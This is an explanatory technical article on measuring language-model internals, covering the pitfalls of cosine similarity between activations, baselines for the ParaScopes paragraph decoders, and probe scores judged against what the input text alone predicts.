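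The cosines between a softmax classifier's label vectors do not determine which rankings of the labels are possible. Suppose four tokens have the label vectors (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The last token can win, since an activation of (1, 1) gives it a score of 2 and no other token more than 1. If its vector shrinks to (0.3, 0.3), every cosine stays the same, but the token can never win, because its score is now always a weighted average of the other three scores. Nielsen and Grivas show that the cosines between *differences* of label vectors do determine the possible rankings. The differences matter because one token outranks another when the activation has a positive dot product with the difference between their vectors.

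Like the labels, the activations are not fixed. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) restates a known theorem about models of this form, including language models that predict the next token. If two models always assign the same probabilities, and their vectors span all the available dimensions, then an invertible linear map turns one model's final activations into the other's. Such a map can rotate the space and stretch it by different amounts in different directions. Steck and colleagues' D is the special case without rotation.

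Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues conclude in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that a similarity measure should not change under transformations that leave a model's outputs unchanged. The cosine between two activations can change under such transformations, but the classification accuracy of a linear probe does not, at least if nothing penalises large weights, because the probe's weights can adjust to undo any invertible linear map.

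The theorem covers only the last layer, and a real model has one particular set of activations, which training did not produce arbitrarily. The model's cosines could still track similarity in meaning quite well, but this has to be shown by measurement, because the model's outputs do not guarantee it.

### Narrow cones and dominating dimensions

Before there were large language models, researchers had noticed that word frequency could distort cosine similarity. *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks* (2016) describes how, in older systems that gave each word a single fixed vector, pairs of words with similar frequency had higher cosines than their meanings justified. Zhou and colleagues later found that cosines in BERT, an early transformer, understated the similarity of frequent words. This happened even between two uses of the same word, and it remained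 after they controlled for words with several meanings.

*How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) measured how similar the activations of unrelated words are in ELMo, BERT and GPT-2. If activations pointed evenly in all directions, two random words would have an average cosine of 0. In GPT-2 the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer, because the activations lie in a narrow cone, a condition known as anisotropy. Even a cosine of 0.95 can then be a sign of difference. In Ethayarajh's example, a word's activations in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 in a layer where random words average 0.99, so they are less alike than the activations of unrelated words.

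Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a handful of dimensions cause the crowding. A cosine is a sum with one term for each dimension, so they calculated each dimension's share of it for 500,000 random pairs of tokens in GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, whose activations have 768 dimensions. In two late layers of XLNet, a single dimension supplied about 99% of the average cosine. In XLNet's final layer, the dimension with the largest share had an average value of 180, while the others averaged about −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

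A large entry that never varied would raise every cosine by a similar amount and might leave the ranking of pairs intact. Timkey and van Schijndel therefore deleted the top dimension and checked how well the new cosines predicted the old ones. The new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in XLNet's final layer and 5% in BERT's second-to-last layer. In GPT-2's final layer, they explained 82% after one deletion but 23% after the top three dimensions were deleted. In Word2vec, an older system with fixed word vectors, they explained over 98% even after five deletions. Similarity rankings in a late layer can thus depend on fewer than five of 768 entries.

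The dimensions that dominated the cosine had much less effect on the models' predictions. Timkey and van Schijndel set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions barely changed the predictions, though the mismatch was milder in BERT. These dimensions responded mainly to full stops and to the first position in the text, so a high cosine between two activations could mean only that both came from the start of a text.

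All of these models are small and old by current standards, but recent work finds related effects in newer ones. Mitra and Kumar (2026), in *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant*, studied the common practice of averaging the activations of all the tokens in a text and comparing texts by the cosine of these averages. They model each activation as a shared offset plus random noise. Averaging cancels noise but not the offset, so longer texts end up closer to the offset and therefore closer to one another. For texts of m and n tokens,

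average cosine ≈ 1 / √((1 + r/m)(1 + r/n))

where r is the average squared length of the noise divided by the squared length of the offset. In their simulation with random vectors of 4,096 entries, r was about 41. By this formula, two 10-token texts would have an average cosine of 0.20, two 100-token texts 0.71 and two 1,000-token texts 0.96, although none of the vectors has any content.

Mitra and Kumar applied this to the claim that code-writing models represent other programming languages in a Python-like form. Across 164 problems, the ratio of the shortest to the longest version of a program accounted for 52% to 75% of the variance in how close Python seemed to the other languages, depending on the model. They argue less convincingly that Python looked special because its short programs inflated its cosines. In their own formula, shorter texts have lower cosines. The dependence on length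 is still well supported, and a researcher who compares texts of different lengths has to allow for it.

### Where training gives the cosine a meaning

The free rescaling that Steck and colleagues found came from training with dot products and then measuring cosines. They first suggested training with the cosine itself, and *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) builds on this suggestion. If training requires every item embedding to have length 1, it no longer permits stretching some dimensions, because that would usually give some embeddings the wrong length. Giving the embeddings length 1 after training does not help, because the cosine already divides by length and the arbitrary stretching has already changed the angles.

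Bouhsine's claim to prove that the requirement rules out every D is too strong. The embeddings (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) have length 1 and a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first coordinate by 1.22 and the second by 0.71 turns them into (0.87, 0.50) and (0.87, −0.50), which still have length 1 but a cosine of 0.5. Such exceptions disappear when many items point in varied directions, so the conclusion holds in most realistic cases. PulseAugur, a site that aggregates research papers, lists the paper as withdrawn by its author.

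Most self-supervised methods, which learn from data without human labels, use the cosine between embeddings in training, according to *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues, 2025). *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations* (2022) calls the cosine a natural choice for models trained this way. CLIP, for example, learns to give an image and its caption a high cosine and mismatched pairs a low one. The cosine then measures whatever likeness training rewarded, which for CLIP is belonging to the same image-caption pair. Bouhsine also counts sentence-transformers, a widely used family of text-embedding models, among the models trained with cosines. The problem of free rescaling is therefore least serious for scores that compare the embeddings of two whole texts.

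The problem is more serious for a language model's own activations, because the model is usually trained to predict tokens, with no target for the cosine between two activations. Ignoring their length has some justification. *Size Doesn't Matter*, a 2026 conference paper on sparse autoencoders (networks that break an activation down into simpler features), points out that language models normalise the residual stream before each sublayer reads it. The paper therefore replaces the autoencoder's dot product with a learned blend of cosine and length, which could have returned to the plain dot product during training but never did.

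This supports ignoring length, as cosine similarity does, because the layers largely ignore it too. But cosine similarity also gives a unit of activation the same weight in every dimension, while the layers multiply each dimension by learned weights. Timkey and van Schijndel's deletions show how unequal those weights can be.

### Checking a cosine

Centring removes a shared offset by subtracting the average activation, taken over a broad sample from the same layer, before computing the cosine. Standardising also divides each dimension by its standard deviation, so that no dimension dominates merely because it varies a lot. Centring alone may not be enough. For example, if the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) come from a space with an average of (0, 0) and standard deviations of 10 and 1, centring leaves their cosine at 0.98, but standardising turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine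 of 0.

Timkey and van Schijndel compared these corrections by how well cosines between words agreed with people's similarity ratings on four datasets. Centring alone helped in most models, but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three dimensions have exceptionally high variance. Standardising worked best overall and improved agreement everywhere except in BERT's early layers. It also overturned an earlier conclusion that the last layers lose information about word meaning, because after standardising they agreed with people about as well as the middle layers did.

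Standardising magnifies dimensions that hardly vary, including any that contain only noise. Its result also depends on the choice of axes, so the corrected cosine, unlike the original, can change under rotation. Whitening rescales along the directions in which the data vary and removes the correlations between dimensions. Cosines after whitening stay the same under any invertible linear map, which answers the objection from the softmax theorem. But whitening treats every direction as equally important, which may be just as wrong for the model as the original scale.

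Comparing a score with the scores of unrelated pairs requires no change to the vectors. Ethayarajh subtracted the average cosine between random words in the same layer from every score. After this correction, GPT-2's vectors for words in the same sentence were no more similar than its vectors for random words. The unrelated pairs should match the related ones in text length, word frequency and position, since all three can affect the cosine.

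*Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) computed the cosine between the activations for every spoken or recorded label and every written one, such as the sound of a dog with the words "dog" and "cat". Between 88% and 100% of the variance in these cosines came from labels that had high or low cosines with everything. The extra similarity of matching pairs accounted for less than 2% when the labels were emotions, genders or languages, and at most 9.7% when they were animals. Matching pairs were more similar, but their raw cosines mostly reflected how high or low each label's cosines were in general.

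Unrelated pairs can still be too low a baseline for a decoder, because one that ignores the activation and always returns the same vector can score higher. If unrelated targets have an average cosine of c with one another, a decoder that always returns their average direction has an average cosine of √c with them. In a space where c is 0.6, as in GPT-2's middle layers, this constant output scores 0.77. A decoder with an average cosine of 0.75 would score well above the unrelated pairs but below the constant output.

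Cosine scores that rank pairs correctly may still not measure how similar each pair is. In *Calibrated Similarity For Reliable Geometric Analysis Of Embedding Spaces*, Tacheny (2026) finds that raw cosines from pretrained embedding models rank pairs much as people do, but fall in a narrow, high range whether or not the texts are related. Tacheny corrects this with isotonic regression, which maps cosines to human ratings using a curve that never decreases. This makes the scores easier to interpret without reversing the order of any two pairs.

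The remaining check is to repeat the analysis with another measure, such as rank correlation. This replaces each entry with its rank within the vector, so an entry of 180 counts for no more than the highest rank. Timkey and van Schijndel found that rank correlation improved agreement with human judgements in every layer of every model, though often by less than standardising did. It is easy to try because it needs no sample of other activations. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compares nineteen measures and concludes that the degree of anisotropy determines whether cosine or a rank-based measure does better.

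Mitra and Kumar used linear CKA, which measures how far the tokens that are similar in one set of activations are also similar in the other. In CodeLlama-7B, Python seemed closer to the other languages under the cosine when the programs had similar lengths (a standardised coefficient of +0.86), but slightly further away under CKA (−0.37). Unequal stretching of the activations alters CKA too. Mitra and Kumar report a CKA of 0.9997 between English and French sentences in Mistral-7B and take it as evidence that the model represents the two languages almost identically. A few dominating dimensions could produce the same figure, so it needs the same checks as a cosine. If two measures disagree, a researcher has to find out which property of the activations causes the disagreement before relying on either.

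## What an average similarity can hide

Even if cosine similarity works well for each pair of texts, the average over many pairs can mislead. A decoder that is vaguely right every time can have a higher average than one that is sometimes exactly right. Something like this seems to have happened in Pochinkov and colleagues' ParaScopes experiment, where the decoder with the higher average cosine recovered far fewer of the upcoming paragraph's details.

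### The decoders and their baselines

Pochinkov and colleagues used one model to turn a million web texts into writing requests, each specifying a document type, title, topics and length, and another, Llama 3.2 3B, to respond to them. The responses contained about ten million paragraphs. The decoders take as input Llama's activations at the paragraph break, a single token that Llama processes just before it starts the next paragraph.

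Continuation ParaScope copies these activations into a fresh run of Llama and needs no training. *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues) had already shown that moving this one token's activations transfers information about the following paragraph.

TAE ParaScope uses a linear map, fitted on 100,000 examples, to predict a vector that the SONAR autoencoder decodes. The map's input is what the last 12 of Llama's 28 layers added to the residual stream at the break. For both decoders, the cosine compares text embeddings from Qwen 3 Embed 0.6B, a separate embedding model.

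The averages are easier to compare after rescaling them so that the blind baseline is 0 and regeneration from the full context is 1:

rescaled score = (cosine − 0.20) / (0.82 − 0.20)

| Text compared with the real paragraph | Average cosine | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Written from a blank context (blind baseline) | 0.20 | 0 |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| Written after five revealed tokens | 0.50 | 0.48 |
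| TAE ParaScope | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Regenerated from the full context | 0.82 | 1 |

Regeneration scores below 1 on the original scale because Llama chooses its words partly at random and so rarely writes the same paragraph twice. SONAR itself loses little. When Pochinkov and colleagues encoded the real paragraphs with SONAR and decoded them, the results had an average cosine of 0.94 with the originals.

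TAE ParaScope therefore scores a little over halfway between the blind baseline and regeneration. It may recover more or less than half of the paragraph's content, because equal increases in cosine similarity don't necessarily correspond to equal gains in content.

### Right subject, wrong details

Pochinkov and colleagues used the language model GPT-4o-mini to score the decoded paragraphs on a rubric that rates subject and detail separately. A subject score of 2 means that the two texts come from related fields, such as history and archaeology, and a 4 means that they have exactly the same topic. A detail score of 1 means that the texts share basic details without specifics, and a 2, labeled "moderate depth", means that they also share some supporting facts.

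TAE ParaScope scored at least 2 for subject in 76% of cases and Continuation ParaScope in 43%, compared with 4% for the blind baseline. The two decoders were close on basic details, at 57% and 52%. But the ranking reversed on moderate detail, which TAE ParaScope reached in only 3% of cases and Continuation ParaScope in 15%. Text written after five revealed tokens reached it in 17% of cases, and regenerated text in 79%. The conclusion that the activations are about as informative as five tokens of future text therefore fits the cosine scores of both decoders, but it fits the moderate-detail results of only Continuation ParaScope.

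The paper prints five randomly chosen examples. In one, the real paragraph describes a 2015 poetry conference in Toronto. TAE ParaScope described a 2019 poetry conference in Cologne, while Continuation ParaScope wrote a template with blanks for the year, the place and the field. In another, the real paragraph is about migraine triggers. TAE ParaScope wrote about migraine symptoms and Continuation ParaScope wrote about sleep. Continuation ParaScope got the details right in none of the five, which is unsurprising if it does so in about one case in seven.

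The conference in Cologne also shows why a specific detail in the decoded text is weak evidence that the activations contained it. SONAR's decoder has to turn any vector it receives into a sentence, and it can add a city and a year that were never in the activations.

GPT-4o-mini's grades can be wrong too, and a different rubric might set a different threshold for moderate detail. But a rubric at least measures subject and detail separately, while a cosine between whole texts combines them.

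### Other similarity measures and their biases

The reversal does not depend on the choice of embedding model. With all-mpnet-base-v2 instead of Qwen, TAE ParaScope averaged 0.51, Continuation ParaScope 0.33, text written after five revealed tokens 0.44, and regenerated text 0.82. TAE ParaScope's lead over Continuation ParaScope grew from 0.12 to 0.18.

On BLEURT, a similarity measure trained on human judgements of text, TAE ParaScope scored about 0.40 and Continuation ParaScope 0.36, compared with 0.19 for the blind baseline and 0.62 for regeneration. Rescaled as the cosines were, the two decoders' scores are about 0.50 and 0.40, a narrower gap than with Qwen, where they were 0.56 and 0.37. The decoders rank in the same order on all three measures, but each measures overall resemblance, so the matching order is only weak evidence that TAE ParaScope recovers more detail.

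Pochinkov and colleagues also have doubts about the cosines, citing research showing that embedding models give too much weight to the first few tokens of a text. This favours the baseline with revealed tokens, which starts with the right words by design. It may also favour Continuation ParaScope, because the last layer's activation at the break largely determines the next token. In one of the five examples, its text and the real paragraph both begin "In conclusion, the concept of", but one continues with nothingness and the other with meritocracy. Removing the first few tokens from both texts before embedding them would show how much this matters.

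Their other concern is very short paragraphs. A model that lacks the earlier text may keep writing where Llama, with the full context, would have stopped, which would lower the score of a text that began correctly.

### Predicting an average of possible paragraphs

The reversal may plausibly come from how TAE ParaScope learns, though this is not a finding of the paper. Its map is a linear regression, which normally minimises squared error. When several outcomes are possible, the prediction with the lowest expected squared error is their average. *Deep multi-scale video prediction beyond mean square error* (Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun, 2015) describes this effect in video. If a pixel is equally likely to take either of two values, squared error is lowest for the value halfway between them, even if the pixel almost never takes that value. Networks trained to minimise squared error therefore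 produce blurry frames.

Suppose a paragraph could continue in two equally likely ways, with embeddings (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0.8, 0, 0.6). The 0.8 represents the topic, which both continuations share, and each 0.6 represents the details of one continuation. Both vectors have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.64.

The average of the two is (0.8, 0.3, 0.3), which has a length of √0.82, or about 0.906. Its cosine with either version is:

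(0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6) / 0.906 = 0.82 / 0.906 ≈ 0.91

A decoder that picks one version has a cosine of 1 when it is right and 0.64 when it is wrong, an average of 0.82. The blurred prediction has a higher average cosine, even though it never gives the right details and picking one version gives them half of the time. It also has a lower average squared error, 0.18 compared with 0.36.

The same arithmetic applies to the regeneration baseline, because a regenerated paragraph is a specific guess at what Llama will write. If regenerations of the same paragraph have a cosine of 0.82 with one another, a text whose embedding lay at their centre would have an average cosine of about √0.82, or 0.91, with them. A decoder could in principle score higher than regeneration by producing text that is vaguer than Llama's own.

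The real experiment is less direct than the example, because the map predicts a SONAR vector and Qwen compares the texts only after decoding. But *SONAR-LLM* (Dragunov, Rahmatullaev and colleagues, 2025) provides related evidence from SONAR's own space. It trained models to read a story as a series of SONAR vectors and predict the next sentence's vector. Some minimised the squared error of the predicted vector, while others minimised the error in the words that SONAR's decoder produced from it. GPT-4o rated the coherence of the largest models' stories at 1.3 with squared error and 6.0 with the word-based objective.

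Mistakes can accumulate over a whole story, but the gap was also large for a single sentence. On ROUGE-L, which measures how much the wording overlaps with the real sentence, the model trained with squared error scored 26.1 and the one trained with the word-based objective scored 39.4. These results fit the averaging explanation but do not show that averaging caused the gap. The models also took text as input, not another model's activations.

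Pochinkov and colleagues also tried a more flexible, nonlinear map, which scored 0.50 under all-mpnet-base-v2, about the same as the linear map's 0.51. The training objective could explain this, since a more flexible map trained on squared error would still learn to predict the average. But the scores would also be similar if the activations held no further detail. Someone could test whether the objective is the obstacle by training the map through SONAR's decoder, as Dragunov and colleagues did, and seeing whether moderate detail becomes more common than 3%.

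### Different distributions with the same average

An average cosine of 0.5 can come from decoded paragraphs that all score 0.5, or from a set where half score 0.82 and half score 0.18. In the first case, every paragraph is about as close to the original as text written after five revealed tokens. In the second, half of the paragraphs match the original as well as regenerated text typically does, and the other half score slightly below the blind baseline.

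The standard deviation distinguishes these two cases, since it is 0 for the uniform scores and 0.32 for the split ones, but it is often less helpful. Under all-mpnet-base-v2, both ParaScopes decoders had a standard deviation of 0.20, despite their very different results on the rubric. If scores have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, half could be 0.3 and half 0.7. Alternatively, four in five could be 0.4 and the rest 0.9, and only this second set would include near-exact matches.

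A plot of all the scores shows the difference, and so does the share of cases above a threshold chosen in advance. Pochinkov and colleagues plot the cosines and report the share of paragraphs at each rubric level. Without these, a reader would see only that TAE ParaScope scored higher.

They also tested whether different decoders do well on the same paragraphs, using Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely. It was 0.82 between the linear and nonlinear maps but only 0.43 between the linear map and Continuation ParaScope. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.43 means the two decoders agree on which paragraph is easier to decode in about 72% of pairs. A low score for one paragraph is therefore weak evidence that the model had no plan for it, because another decoder might have found one.

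### Keeping the best of 64 attempts

In a later experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, Pochinkov and colleagues generated 64 texts from each set of activations and used the ones that best matched the reference texts. They did this to measure what information was available rather than the luck of a single attempt.

If the cosines of the attempts follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 is on average about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Scoring by the best attempt therefore favours decoders whose output varies a lot. If one decoder's attempts at a paragraph average 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and another's average 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, their best attempts will average about 0.55 and 0.63, so the decoder with the lower mean will rank higher.

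Taking the best attempt also hides how rare a success is. A decoder that finds the right topic once in twenty attempts has a 96% chance of finding it at least once in 64 attempts. Choosing the best attempt also requires having the real paragraph to compare against, so nobody could use this method to find out what a model is about to write.

Picking the best of 64 attempts is less of a problem in this experiment than in a headline score, because it raises scores in every condition and every condition had the same number of attempts. Pochinkov and colleagues asked the model to write about cleaning a house and then about either kidney disease or monster trucks. They combined early-layer activations from one version with late-layer activations from the other, and looked at which topic the generated text resembled. The first 25 of the model's 42 layers changed the similarity by less than 0.05,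 while layers 25 to 35 changed it by 0.15 to 0.25. Selection is unlikely to explain this difference, although a single pair of topics is little evidence about the model in general. Interpreting the level of a best-of-64 score would also require comparing it with the best of 64 attempts from a blank context.

### What a reader could guess

Someone who reads an article about migraine up to a paragraph break would guess that the next paragraph is also about migraine, without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. Llama's writing requests made this guess especially easy because they included a title and topics. A decoder could therefore get the subject right just because the activations retain the topic of the text so far.

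None of the baselines rules this out. The blind baseline has no access to the earlier text, and the revealed tokens come from the paragraph that the decoder is supposed to predict. Regeneration uses the earlier text, but Llama does the writing, so the score includes the effect of anything Llama has planned. The appendices raise the number of revealed tokens to 100 (with little improvement after 20) and add other similarity measures, but they include no baseline that guesses from the earlier text without using Llama.

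In the missing baseline, a different model would read the preceding text and write the next paragraph. A strong model would probably beat both decoders, since Llama itself reaches 0.82 with the full text. A weak guess, such as a paragraph written from the title alone, would be a more informative place to start. If that scored 0.55, TAE ParaScope's average would not be evidence of anything beyond the topic.

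A predictor could also work entirely in SONAR's space. *Large Concept Models*, from Meta, describes models that predict the next sentence's SONAR embedding. The exploratory post *Using Base LCM to Monitor LLMs* tests whether such a model can predict another language model's output.

An even easier check, which needs no new model, is to compare each decoded paragraph with the other paragraphs of the same document. If these cosines were about as high as those with the next paragraph, the decoder would be recovering the document's subject and little about what comes next.

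The same doubt applies more strongly where Pochinkov and colleagues tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the end of the writing request. The request lists the topics to cover, so a short summary of it might match the real outline as well as the decoded one does. The decoded outlines matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even basic details. In one example, an outline about *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species about three and a half feet tall, became one about "small-scale dinosaurs".

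### What the experiment supports

The experiment is good evidence that the next paragraph's subject can be decoded from the activations at the paragraph break, at least for one small model and short, structured writing. Both decoders did far better on subject than the blind baseline, and one of them was not trained for the task. Continuation ParaScope's 15% also suggests that the activations sometimes contain more specific information.

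Another test, on Gemma-2-9B, depends less on what a reader could guess. Pochinkov and colleagues ran Continuation ParaScope on tokens before, at and after the break between two paragraphs, using twenty pairs of topics. The average cosine similarity with the second paragraph was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The topics were fixed in advance, so anyone who read the request would have known the second topic from the start. The increase therefore reflects a change in the model's activations.

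A decoder that starts in the middle of a paragraph will usually finish that paragraph first, which lowers the similarity to the next one. A low score there does not show that the model lacked information about the next paragraph. When Pochinkov and colleagues inserted a break five tokens early, the cosine similarity was already 0.45, compared with 0.62 at the original position. The model seems to have been able to retrieve the next topic earlier, once there was a break.

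Whether this amounts to planning depends on why the information is there. *Distillation of Do Language Models Plan for Future Tokens*, a research summary, distinguishes "pre-caching", in which a model gives up some accuracy on the current token to help with later ones, from "breadcrumbs", in which work done for the current token happens to help later. A model needs information about a paragraph's subject to predict its first word, so the subject could be decodable at the break without any preparation for the rest. The summary reports that preventing pre-caching during training made little difference to GPT-2's performance on ordinary text, which suggests that breadcrumbs were more important in that model.

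Both kinds of information would raise a decoder's score. Pochinkov and colleagues do not determine how much the model's performance depends on the signals they decoded. *What's the Plan?*, by contrast, reports that steering a model's activations can change the rhyme it produces.

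## How much of the score the input text explains

The ParaScopes experiment had no baseline that made predictions from the earlier text without using the model. Other probe scores need such a baseline too. A researcher has to measure how well the text alone predicts the property, and then how much the activations improve that prediction.

### No activation holds more information than its input

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a property T and an activation R,

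I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about T, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows R. According to the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on a text can increase its mutual information with anything else. This is why activations cannot hold information about T that the text lacks.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, assume that BERT never produces the same vector for two different sentences, which is very likely when each vector has hundreds of entries. Someone could then in principle recover the sentence from its vector, so the two must hold the same amount of information. A perfect probe would therefore find as much grammar in the raw sentence as in BERT's vector. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that we would learn about language from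 such a probe, not about BERT.

They also compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector whatever its context, in eleven languages. For parts of speech, BERT did better in only five languages, by less than 9% of the total uncertainty. For the grammatical relation between two words, such as subject or object, it did better in all eleven, by at most 12%. The largest difference was in English, where fastText left 1.00 of the 4.48 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45.

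In the other six languages, BERT seemed to hold slightly less information about parts of speech than fastText. This is impossible in theory, because BERT's activations determine the word, but real probes learn from limited data and cannot extract all the information. Pimentel and colleagues therefore urged researchers to study how easy information is to extract, though they did not define ease of extraction.

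*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as how much the best predictor in a fixed family, such as all linear predictors, improves when it receives the input. An encrypted message has the same mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but almost none of it is usable without the key, so decrypting the message creates usable information. For linear predictors with squared error, usable information equals R² multiplied by the variance of the target, so the R² of a linear probe already measures it.

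Suppose the input is two random bits, a and b, and the label is 1 when they differ. No linear predictor based on a and b does better than a constant guess, so R² is 0. If a layer adds the product ab as a feature, a linear probe can compute a + b − 2ab, which equals the label, and R² is 1. The mutual information with the label is one bit both before and after the layer, but a linear probe can use it only after. A probe score can therefore be evidence of what a model has computed or made accessible, as long as simpler features of the input don't reach the same score.

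### Floor, ceiling and recovered share

Garg places each probe score between two reference points. The floor is the best score that a chosen set of simple inputs, O, can reach. The ceiling is the best score that the full input, I, can reach. For R² they are:

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here E[Var(T | O)] is the average variance that T still has for someone who knows O. Garg calls the difference between ceiling and floor the headroom. The share of it that a probe recovers is:

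U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The rescaled ParaScopes scores had the same form, but their lower reference point was the blind baseline instead of a guess from the earlier text.

Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how much a gene's activity varies between cells. The floor used only how thoroughly the laboratory had read each cell. The probe recovered similar shares of the gap between floor and ceiling on two datasets, 57% and 52%, although its R² scores of 0.81 and 0.57 make the model seem much better on the first. The floors were 0.60 and 0.13, and both ceilings were 0.97.

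The floor is not a minimum, and a probe can score below it, as happened with the board game Othello. In Othello, a player who traps a line of the opponent's discs flips them to the other colour. Li and colleagues trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves, and reported in 2022 that probes could read from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty. But many discs still have the colour they had when a player placed them. Garg fitted a classifier that knows who played on each square and how long ago, but never works out which discs have flipped. It was right about 80% of squares. The moves fully determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1. A linear probe on the activations scored 0.74:

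U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30

The negative share means that the linear probe recovered less than can be predicted from the placement of the discs, so its accuracy is no evidence that the model works out the flips. The shortfall is this large partly because the floor of 0.80 came from gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many small decision trees, while the probe was linear. With a linear floor of 0.76, Garg obtained a share of −0.07, a smaller shortfall that supports the same conclusion.

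A nonlinear probe scored 0.89 and recovered 45% of the headroom. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues proposed using the labels "mine", "theirs" and "empty" instead, from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, a linear probe scored 0.99 against a floor of 0.81, recovering 92% of the headroom.

The difference between the two sets of labels resembles the two-bit example. A disc is black if it is "mine" and black is about to move, or if it is "theirs" and white is about to move. A linear probe cannot combine the two facts in this way, even if the activation holds both. A low share can therefore mean the experimenter chose labels that do not match how the model stores the property.

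### Two ways the headroom can vanish

The headroom shrinks if the floor rises or the ceiling falls, and either change can make a raw score misleading. Garg studied both changes with small transformers, the largest with about 794,000 parameters, trained on simulated meta-analyses, which combine several studies to estimate one underlying effect. For each of 32 studies, the model received an estimate of the effect and its sampling variance, σ², which measures the error from studying a limited sample. It did not receive τ², which measures how much the true effect varies between studies.

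The ideal weight for a study is 1 / (σ² + τ²), where σ² is the study's sampling variance and τ² is the variance between studies. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of these weights. The floor used only the sampling variances, while the ceiling also used the estimates, because their scatter is evidence about τ². Garg wrote the simulation, so both could be calculated exactly by numerical integration.

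Garg then tested the largest model on data in which sampling error was much more important than variation between studies:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Recovered share | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The recovered share rose slightly because the ceiling fell even more than the score did. The model's representation seems to have deteriorated if we compare the raw scores without accounting for the lower ceiling.

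Garg calls one cause of vanishing headroom weak target sensitivity. The target barely depends on the hidden quantity, so simple inputs predict it almost as well as the full input does. If σ² is 10, raising τ² from 0 to 0.5 changes a study's weight only from 0.100 to 0.095. If σ² is 0.1, the same increase lowers the weight from 10 to 1.7. Garg proves that

headroom ≤ E[L² × Var(Z | O)] / Var(T)

where Z is the hidden quantity and L is the fastest rate at which the target changes with it.

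The other cause is weak identification, in which the target depends on the hidden quantity but the input says little about it. Noisy estimates scatter widely whether or not the true effects differ, so their scatter is poor evidence about τ². In this case,

headroom ≤ M² × I(X; Z | O) / (2 × Var(T))

where M is the largest change in the target that Z can cause, and I(X; Z | O) is the information that the additional evidence X provides about Z (in natural units, not bits). Weak identification explains most of the change in the meta-analysis experiment, since the ceiling fell by 0.35 while the floor rose by only 0.08.

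The share stayed stable even though the largest model performed worse on the shifted data relative to an ideal estimator that is given τ². Its prediction error was 3% above the ideal error on the original data and about twice the ideal error on the shifted data. Some of this excess is unavoidable because the model has to infer τ², but the model may also have used the information in its activations less effectively.

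With language models, the floor rises when the text states the property outright. The ceiling falls when the text contains little information about it, as when a probe is used to predict someone's age from a one-line question about the weather.

### Four published claims against a text baseline

Garg applied the method to four well-known probing results, about places, Othello, truth and users. For all but Othello, the floors came from n-grams, which are short runs of letters or words that a classifier can count without any information about their meaning. In principle, a place name contains all the information the model was given, so these floors measure usable information, meaning what a classifier can learn from spelling or wording with only the probe's training examples. The headroom includes both what the model computes from the text and what it memorized in training.

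Scores for places are R² and the rest are accuracies. Where there are two figures, the first is for the smaller model.

| Probe target | Text floor | Probe score | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Othello, black or white (linear probe) | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
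| Othello, mine or theirs (linear probe) | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Truth, from number comparisons to translations | 0.49 | 0.97 / 0.97 | 0.94 |
| User's age | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| User's gender | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| User's education | 0.97 | 0.96 | −0.24 |
| User's socioeconomic status | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.14 |

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that Llama-2 represents the coordinates of places. Spelling alone predicts a good deal about location, since names in the same region look alike and some entries include their state, such as "Iowa's Dallas County". The probes still recovered 63% to 77% of the headroom above what spelling predicts for world and US places, so the claim holds at those scales.

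For New York City, neither model's score is clearly above the floor, the score that the input text alone can produce. The larger model's score of 0.36 is within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37, and the smaller model's is below that interval. A larger model may simply make better use of borough names and numbers in the text, though Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a map of the city. In their own test, probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of training.

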